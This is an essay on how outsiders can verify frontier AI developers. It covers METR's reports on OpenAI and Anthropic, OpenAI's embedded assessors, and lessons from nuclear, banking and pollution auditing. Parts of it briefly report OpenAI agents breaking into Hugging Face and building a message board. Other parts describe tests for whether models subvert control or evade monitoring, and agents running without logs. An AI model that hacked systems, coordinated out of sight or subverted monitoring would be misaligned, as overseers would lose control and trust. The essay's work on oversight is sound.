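OpenAI's own account covered more of this material. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company released a 37-page post-mortem on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report. The outside team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was not part of their task.

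OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published version except the broad scope and terms of the work. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

METR also discloses that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its findings. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argues that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. The objection is reasonable, but the published findings are embarrassing enough to suggest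 that OpenAI did not use redaction to hide the main facts. The limits on the investigation's scope probably protected OpenAI more than redaction did, because they largely excluded the company's own conduct.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next assignment at Anthropic, for which it took no payment, was much longer. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development, because if a developer's models improve themselves quickly, its safety measures may not keep up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October.

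METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied staff surveys and internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR had far more time than it had at OpenAI and could look at Anthropic's conduct as well as its models, but it had less access than a senior employee has.

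METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Its main calculation gave 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

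The stay also produced a second opinion on a company's own safety judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator would want this kind of finding because the duties in a safety framework often depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer normally decides whether it has.

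Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

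These terms protected METR's conclusions better than the evidence for them. The public can learn what METR thinks and roughly what was left out, but mostly has to trust METR's judgement. As with the Illinois audits, a regulator would need the unredacted version.

### The pledges and OpenAI's terms

While METR was at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, relevant to security or confidential to third parties, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

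On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to retest the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internal activity, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but plans to publish some findings.

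Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, have described their terms in detail. The table compares these terms with those of METR's stay at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much does AI speed up the company's research? | Could models work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | How well do the company's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour? |
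| People and time | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
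| Extra limit on publication | None reported | Conditions on using what employees say | No results about internal-only models |
| May the assessor explain how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the plan that comes closest to what a regulator would need, because the plan tests stated claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control (the safeguards that keep a model or its successors in check), that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

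Assessors can check the first claim against training data and the practice tasks, and the second by red-teaming. To check the third, they need records of how OpenAI's staff use the models, and for the fourth they need access to both the monitors and the models' reasoning. A person inside the company can in principle combine all this evidence, so embedding inspectors is partly a way to get better access for red-teaming and training-data review. The third claim will be the hardest to confirm, because a clean set of logs is weak evidence if some agents ran without logging.

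Even when embedded at OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumors, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the publication of information that outsiders can't get from a model or a dataset.

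Employees may also hesitate to talk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must inform OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on a pre-approved list. An engineer who wanted to report a problem quietly would therefore be exposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

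OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step towards Altman's promise rather than a retreat from it. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement does not yet fulfil the promise.

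Three safety employees whom OpenAI fired this autumn are more pessimistic. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the firings left former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal until then. They have an obvious grievance against the company, but if their account is right, assessors will learn less from interviews, whatever the contract allows.

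### Objections and replies

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a basic objection to this approach, which is that an assessor can spend months at a company and still be unable to answer the question. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Anthropic employees with full access faced the same uncertainty, so better access alone would not have removed it.

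As in red-teaming, it helps to start from a claim that evidence could disprove, such as "the monitors cover every agent that can change production code". A regulator could require developers to state their claims in this form, then tell the assessor to look for counterexamples and report how many agents and logs they examined.

Developers worry more about trade secrets. Someone who sits among engineers will overhear things that have nothing to do with the assessment, and may later work for a competitor. Companies already manage similar risks in patent lawsuits, where experts may inspect the other side's source code only on a secured computer, can't take copies, and have each inspection logged. An AI developer could use comparable controls and also require assessors to wait before joining a rival. Charnock and colleagues point out that the company's own employees can often move to a rival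 directly, so an assessor with a long enough waiting period may be the smaller risk. On-site access can also be safer than remote access, since a thief could use a remote tester's stolen credentials to reach the model.

The legal risk is harder to remove. Notes and reports can become evidence. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A voluntary scheme therefore puts a company that invites scrutiny at greater legal risk than one that refuses it. The assessor can promise to tell the company about any demand for its records and to ask the court to keep them confidential, but neither step guarantees that they will stay private. Making assessments compulsory for all large developers would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

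Placements are a smaller burden for developers than for assessors, who are scarce. A developer has to provide desks, devices, supervision and staff time, which is little compared with what an incident can cost. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face break-in caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". One organisation, METR, carried out the March pilot and the eleven-week placement at Anthropic, led the Hugging Face investigation, and now plans two more assessments at OpenAI. Staff who spend months at one developer are unavailable to test models at the others.

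The company's power to withhold findings is the most serious weakness for a regulator. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication, leaving only the dates and purpose of the visit public. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the published reports would then be skewed toward those that make developers look good.

Even a narrower restriction can keep a lot out of a public report, as Transluce's terms show. Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model, but it may publish results only about released models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so a public report under the same terms would have had to leave out the results about it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can complain to the committee directly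 about access. That helps if the committee acts, but the committee is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes five safeguards. Evaluators should:

- be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings;
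- come from several organisations with different expertise, and be free to explain where they disagree;
- publish their methods, terms and findings, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects specific interests such as security and privacy;
- have protection against retaliation, including funding that does not disappear after an unwelcome report;
- have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

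OpenAI's programme meets the second condition fairly well, since it involves four organisations with different specialities. It falls short of the fifth, and OpenAI's right to request redaction of any non-public information in Transluce's report is broader than the third would allow. Anthropic's terms for METR were equally broad on redaction. Amodei's pledge is closer to the letter, but METR's stay did not test it, because the stay began a month before the pledge.

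The signatories want evaluators to be free to speak to a company's board and publish their findings, but their five conditions do not include a duty to inform a regulator. A company could meet all five and still withhold its redacted evidence from the state. A regulator that wants to rely on embedded assessors would need a legal right to their full reports and a rule on how quickly assessors must report a serious violation.

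## What have resident inspectors achieved in other industries?

The first embedded assessment of an AI developer took place only in March 2026, so nobody yet knows what years of outside presence at a developer would achieve. US nuclear plants and large banks have hosted government inspectors for decades. Some of these inspectors missed serious problems, or noticed them but did not pursue them, despite having legal powers.

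### Two inspectors at every nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, first tried placing inspectors at plants in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. The NRC launched the full programme in 1978, and every operating plant now has at least two resident inspectors. In 2022 there were about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

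On a typical day, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch staff test or repair equipment, and check whether the company has fixed the faults it recorded. Employees can bring them safety concerns, and when something goes wrong, the residents are the first to evaluate it. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit for more technical inspections.

Residents report serious problems to the plant's operators and to their own managers, and the NRC can then order changes or suspend or revoke the plant's licence. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, records only one order to shut down an operating plant in the agency's first 28 years. The NRC issued it in 1987, after finding that control-room staff at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty.

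Most resident inspectors live near the plant they inspect, so the NRC tries to keep them from growing too close to plant employees. It discourages them from joining social activities with those employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships. It also limits how long they can stay at one plant. The limit was seven years until September 2025, when the commissioners raised it to ten because the NRC was struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of their planned staffing that year (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*).

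The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), a manual for residents at certain nuclear fuel facilities, adds two precautions. Residents must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, so that they can compare it with their own. They should also spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting at night, at weekends or on holidays, without following a predictable pattern.

The effect of resident inspectors is hard to measure. One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems. King (2026) reports in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years. But every plant has resident inspectors, so there are no plants without them for comparison, and operators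 also improved their equipment over the same period.

The NRC treats the improvement as a reason to inspect less. In March 2026 it approved changes that should cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, but it kept at least two resident inspectors at each plant (NRC, 2026). King had assumed in his paper that they would stay, because daily observation helps the agency respond to events and detect new problems early.

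### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked tube in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, when the tube tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which had begun to bulge and crack, held back the high-pressure water.

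If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years.

Inspectors were at the plant throughout that time, and the signs of a leak were not well hidden. The table draws on GAO's report and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

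| Sign | What happened | Why it raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant was leaking from an unknown source | The rate rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8, then stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair | The legal limit was 1 gallon a minute |
| Boric acid clogged the air coolers | Staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed cleaning before | The company blamed a leaking valve, and cleaning became routine |
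| Boric acid and rust clogged the filters of radiation monitors | Staff sometimes changed the filters daily instead of monthly | The company promised to look for the source at the next refuelling |
| Red-brown deposits covered part of the reactor lid | Staff photographed them in April 2000 | The company planned to clean the lid |

The limit on leaks gave false reassurance. The rules allowed up to a gallon a minute from unidentified sources, but no leakage at all through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the lid. The leak at Davis-Besse came through that boundary, but because nobody had traced it, it counted towards the gallon-a-minute allowance.

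The inspectors also lacked the knowledge to interpret the signs. Those the task force interviewed had received no training in this type of corrosion. Others at the NRC knew of tests showing that leaking boric acid solution could eat away steel at about four inches a year, but the agency had not shared this widely with its staff.

The senior resident learned of the deposits at the start of the 2000 refuelling, but he did not tell his supervisor or follow up, because he trusted the company to deal with them. The company restarted the reactor with deposits still on the lid and announced in its newsletter that it had cleaned the lid successfully. Internal auditors reached the same conclusion from paperwork, without looking at the lid or the videotapes of it.

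Davis-Besse also had too few inspectors. It had only one resident inspector for about a year from November 1998, and it received 1,422 hours of inspection in 1999, while the average for single-reactor sites in the region was 2,558. The regional office was busy with troubled plants and considered Davis-Besse a "good performer", so it asked fewer questions there. Senior managers were supposed to visit each plant at least every two years, partly to check that inspectors remained objective, but none from the division that supervised the residents visited Davis-Besse between July 1999 and February 2002.

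Regional staff heard about the clogged coolers and filters at daily meetings for about three years, but nobody saw that the problems were connected. A new oversight system in 2000 made the connection harder to see by limiting inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Since the leak was below the legal limit, it no longer appeared in the reports. The changes that the NRC approved in 2026 again revise the test for "more than minor" and should produce fewer low-level findings. That will save time, but may make it easier to miss small signs that matter only in combination.

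Inspectors who were at the plant every day also learned little about the company's attitude to safety. After the discovery, the NRC found many indications that managers had put production ahead of safety, a problem its routine inspections did not directly assess. GAO recommended that the agency look for early signs of a decline in companies' attitudes to safety, but the NRC disagreed, arguing that this would draw it into managing the plants.

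Even when the NRC suspected a problem, it compromised. In August 2001 it asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their lids for cracks by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until spring. The agency drafted a shutdown order but then let the owner wait until mid-February, although it estimated that the risk exceeded the level it generally tolerated.

Davis-Besse is one failure, and investigators study failures much more closely than problems that inspectors catch early, so it doesn't show that residents are useless. The task force thought that a focused inspection of the leak might have found the damage, and a plant without residents would have been even less likely to get one.

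### Examiners who needed the bank's goodwill

The largest American banks host teams of examiners all year, mainly from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The examiners read internal risk reports, question managers and can demand almost any record. They rate each bank and tell it what to fix, mostly in confidence. Some of their standards are numerical, such as minimum capital, but many require examiners to judge whether the bank manages its risks well.

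In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's internal report described supervisors who deferred too much to banks and a culture in which employees were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." If capture usually sets in that quickly, a ten-year limit on postings does little to prevent it.

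The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, the head of the Fed's team at Goldman called the firm's deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". After the examiners questioned Goldman about the deal, one suggested reassuring the firm that their questions were not a criticism, to avoid discouraging it from disclosing such deals in future.

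Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months, citing her performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit. Excerpts from one employee's recordings can't establish how examiners usually behave, but they fit what Beim had heard three years earlier.

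The examiners at Goldman had a legal right to the information they wanted, but they still worried about losing the bank's goodwill, because examiners have to guess what to ask for when a bank volunteers nothing. Assessors whose access to an AI developer depends on the developer's agreement have even more reason to avoid giving offence.

A large team of inspectors can still look in the wrong places. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, told senators in June 2012 that the agency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. Traders in the bank's London office had recently made bets that eventually cost it more than $6 billion.

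Finding a problem also does not ensure that the bank fixes it. Tarullo (2026) notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic in spring 2023 were three of the four largest bank failures in American history. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed.

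The Federal Reserve has since begun to cut supervision staff and revise its guidance to examiners. Seru (2026) warns in *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* that these changes could make new risks harder to spot.

### Visits, attention and permanent presence

Cases like these can't show what would have happened with more inspection or none. Three studies come closer to showing this, but none compares permanent inspectors with periodic visits.

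The best-designed study is Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), which examined workplace safety inspections in California. The state's safety agency had randomly chosen some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection, so the inspected workplaces should not have differed systematically from the others. The researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 percent more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

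This is strong evidence that occasional visits can change how companies behave. But the inspectors had a detailed safety code and could impose fines, and injuries were common enough to count. A similar trial at AI developers would have only a handful of companies to compare, and the worst harms are too rare to measure.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) studied the effect of supervisors' attention rather than visits. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, and its supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each one. A medium-sized bank may therefore get much more attention in a district of small banks than in one with several very large banks. The researchers used this difference to compare similar banks, and found that those among the largest in their district made less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns, without growing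 more slowly or earning lower profits.

All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in the answer, and they compared matched banks instead of assigning supervisory attention at random. The result supports spending more supervisory hours on a company, but it doesn't show whether examiners should be based inside the bank.

Passalacqua and colleagues studied on-site inspections by the Bank of Italy, which sends teams to banks for limited periods. They compared inspected banks with others that could equally have been chosen. After an inspection, banks were more likely to admit that existing loans had gone bad, which suggests they had been hiding losses in their reports. The inspected banks also moved lending away from weak firms towards more productive ones. This study also tests temporary visits rather than resident inspectors, but it is the most relevant to whether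 a company's reports are true.

There is some evidence that being close to a bank helps examiners. Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises research on the ratings that examiners give banks. Ratings mostly reflect public data, but examiners add non-public information, and they add more when they inspect on site and work nearby. An examiner based a short drive away might still do as well as a resident.

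The evidence therefore supports visits more strongly than permanent presence. Resident inspectors may still be better at noticing gradual changes and responding quickly to incidents, as the NRC believes, but these studies did not test that.

### What carries over to AI

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the NRC's resident inspectors as a precedent for placing full-time auditors inside AI organisations. The auditors would help to enforce an international halt on research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher leaves open which research the halt would forbid, and auditors would need to know this to judge whether an experiment broke the rules.

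Nuclear inspectors have long had such answers. The NRC's staff reviewed the inspection framework they had designed in 1999 and concluded that its basic categories still applied. Banks used to be similarly easy to inspect in some respects. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) describes how banks scored borrowers on a short, stable list of factors, so a supervisor could check both the list and how the bank used it. AI models, by contrast, change continuously, and the companies that use them often rent them from someone else.

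*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that AI regulators also lack the familiar list of likely harms, such as liver damage, that drug regulators work from. A resident at an AI developer would often have to decide whether something strange was dangerous, without a limit like the reactor's gallon a minute.

Some people see this as the best reason to put inspectors on site. A person who watches the work every day may notice a danger that nobody thought of when the rules were written. Few checklists in early 2026 would have included looking for a message board like the one OpenAI's agents built that July. Regulators could also use what residents learn to write better standards.

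The opposing view is that an inspector without a standard has nothing to enforce. If a resident inspector objects to how a developer monitors its agents, and no rule defines adequate monitoring, the company can disagree. The Goldman examiners were in a similar position with a deal they considered legal but shady. An inspector who can only express concern also depends more on good relations with the company, which makes it tempting to stop raising concerns.

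Davis-Besse gives some support to both views. Being on site gave the residents evidence that no routine report would have brought together. But they didn't pursue it, because the leak was below a numerical limit and they assumed that meant it didn't matter. A poorly chosen standard can do more harm than having none if inspectors take it as permission to stop asking questions.

Regulators could combine the two by enforcing a duty to explain. A regulator may not know how many unauthorised actions by AI agents are too many, but it can require the developer to trace each one to its cause within a fixed time and show the resident the evidence. The resident could report a missed deadline or an explanation that didn't fit the logs, without first proving that the action was dangerous. If a similar rule had required the company at Davis-Besse to trace any lasting rise in leakage, however small, someone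 might well have traced the leak to the lid years earlier.

Residents would still need help from specialists. In its manual for fuel facilities, the NRC expects residents to be generalists and leaves in-depth work to visiting experts. A resident at an AI developer could track changes and call in red-teamers or data reviewers when something looked wrong. Placing two residents at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would require only twelve people, but even twelve could be hard to find, since the companies pay very highly for the skills they would need and their training would quickly go out of date.

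Rotation may be easier in AI than in nuclear power. Moving a resident away from a reactor wastes years of knowledge about equipment that changes slowly. AI developers replace their models and much of their software so often that rotating inspectors every year or two would waste less knowledge. Government inspectors could also spend time at a rival developer each year, as fuel-facility residents do at other sites. A resident who had seen how another company handled the same kind of warning would be less likely to accept an explanation just because it sounded plausible, though the regulator would need strict rules to stop inspectors from revealing one company's trade secrets to another.

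## Can a verifier stay independent of the company it checks?

The examiners at Goldman Sachs had government salaries and legal powers, yet they worried about losing the bank's goodwill. Private verifiers of AI developers have neither, and a developer can influence them by choosing who does the work, paying for it, deciding whether they may come back, and offering them jobs. It doesn't need to make threats, because verifiers can usually guess which findings it would dislike.

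### Four kinds of influence

| What the developer does | Red-teaming | Data review | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the verifier | Hires a team of weaker attackers | Hires copyright specialists when the worry is weapons data | Hires people who already share its staff's outlook |
| Pays the verifier | Buys too few hours to find a difficult jailbreak | Pays enough for keyword searches but not for much reading | Decides on renewal soon after the report |
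| Controls future access | Withholds the version without safeguards next time | Refuses to run awkward queries next time | Ends the placement |
| Offers jobs | Recruits the best attackers | Recruits the reviewers who know its data | Recruits assessors who have spent months with its engineers |

Red-teaming is probably the method most vulnerable to the choice of verifier. If a strong team and a weak team both report that they found no jailbreak, a reader may struggle to tell which result to trust. A careless data review is easier to catch, because a second reviewer can run the same search on the same files. Low pay is a bigger danger in data review, because thorough reading takes a lot of time and a reviewer can skip much of it without this being clear from the report.

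Embedded assessors have the most to fear from losing access, because they can't continue without it, whereas red-teamers can keep attacking a model that is on public sale. METR admitted that concern about future invitations influenced how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack. The developer can also affect findings before the work starts. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method.

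Job offers are also a particular risk for embedded assessors, who work for months beside people who could hire them. An assessor who hopes to join a team may criticise it more gently, and nobody outside the company would know. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to fund its own recruiting.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best measurements of what happens when companies hire their own auditors come from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

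Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying about 24,000 (roughly $480). At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

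The researchers moved about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

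To check the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the other plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

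Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39 percent of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges'.

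The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to lose from honest reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had penalized about one plant in ten by cutting off its electricity or other utilities at least once.

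Because the changes were introduced together, Duflo and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Without rechecks, a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side.

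An AI regulator could easily copy some of this. A second team can attack the same checkpoint or repeat a search of the same dataset, provided the developer has saved both. But it can't repeat a candid conversation with an engineer, so embedded work would be the hardest to recheck. Random assignment would also be less effective than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the study's first year. Frontier AI has only a few suitable evaluators, so a developer could often guess which one would come.

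### Auditors who know the site

Companies that buy from factories abroad often send auditors to check working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers and found that audit teams reported fewer violations if they had been to the supplier before, had less experience or training, or were all male. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

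This study compared existing audits rather than assigning auditors at random, so differences between suppliers may explain part of the pattern. A returning team might find less partly because the supplier fixed the problems the team found last time. Still, the result on payment fits the Gujarat experiment, and the other results point to a difficulty for embedded assessment. Training helps auditors find problems, but an assessor learns a developer's systems largely by spending time there, which also creates ties. One compromise would be to keep the experienced team and add a trained newcomer for each major assessment.

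### Five ways to organise verification

The main proposals for AI differ in who controls these sources of influence.

| Arrangement | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | What decides access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The contract, unless a law grants access |
| Verifiers assigned by the state | A public body | Developers, through a common fund | The law that sets up the scheme |
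| FINRA-style industry body | Nobody, since there is only one | The industry | Developers' consent at first, then a condition of release in the US |
| Government inspectors | The state | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The law |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer picks its insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's terms for cover |

None of these arrangements alone stops verifiers from taking jobs at the companies they check.

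*What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, defends the regulatory-markets approach, in which licensed verifiers rather than developers would design and run the tests. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this approach. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme under which the state may approve up to five verifiers.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still select and pay the verifiers, which rewards leniency. Hadfield and Freedman answer that government could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence. Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat and filed false reports anyway, because hardly anyone checked their work. A licensing agency would therefore need to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally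 changed private auditors' incentives. After the American accounting scandals, Congress created a new body to oversee auditors but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, which three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported.

**Assigned verifiers.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. This is the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. California's AB 1 would also have the state assign embedded evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier developers pay into a common fund as a simpler first step.

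Officials could assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company or a hostile one to its rival. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence, and sees private auditors as a way to preserve neutral expertise. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could come under the same pressure. A random draw among qualified auditors would leave officials less room to interfere, though they would still decide who qualified. The Federation's plan would also make the fees optional, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

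**An industry body.** In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. Supporters see this as a practical way to coordinate the industry. With a single examiner, developers also could not shop around for a lenient one.

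The industry would pay for its own examiner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to address this problem by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board, but public governors can acquire conflicts too. The Council on Foreign Relations article therefore recommends letting AI companies fund shared testing tools but not the writing of standards.

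**Government inspectors.** A company can't dismiss a government inspector or end the inspector's access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) draws this contrast between a bank regulator and METR, whose access Anthropic can revoke. Critics reply that governments lack expertise and may serve the politicians in office. The record of bank examiners also shows that legal powers don't prevent deference to banks. But governments can recruit good people; for example, AISI's testers broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round. Inspectors could also bring in private specialists for particular tests while keeping their legal powers. A duty to publish findings, with narrow exceptions for security, would make political interference easier to notice.

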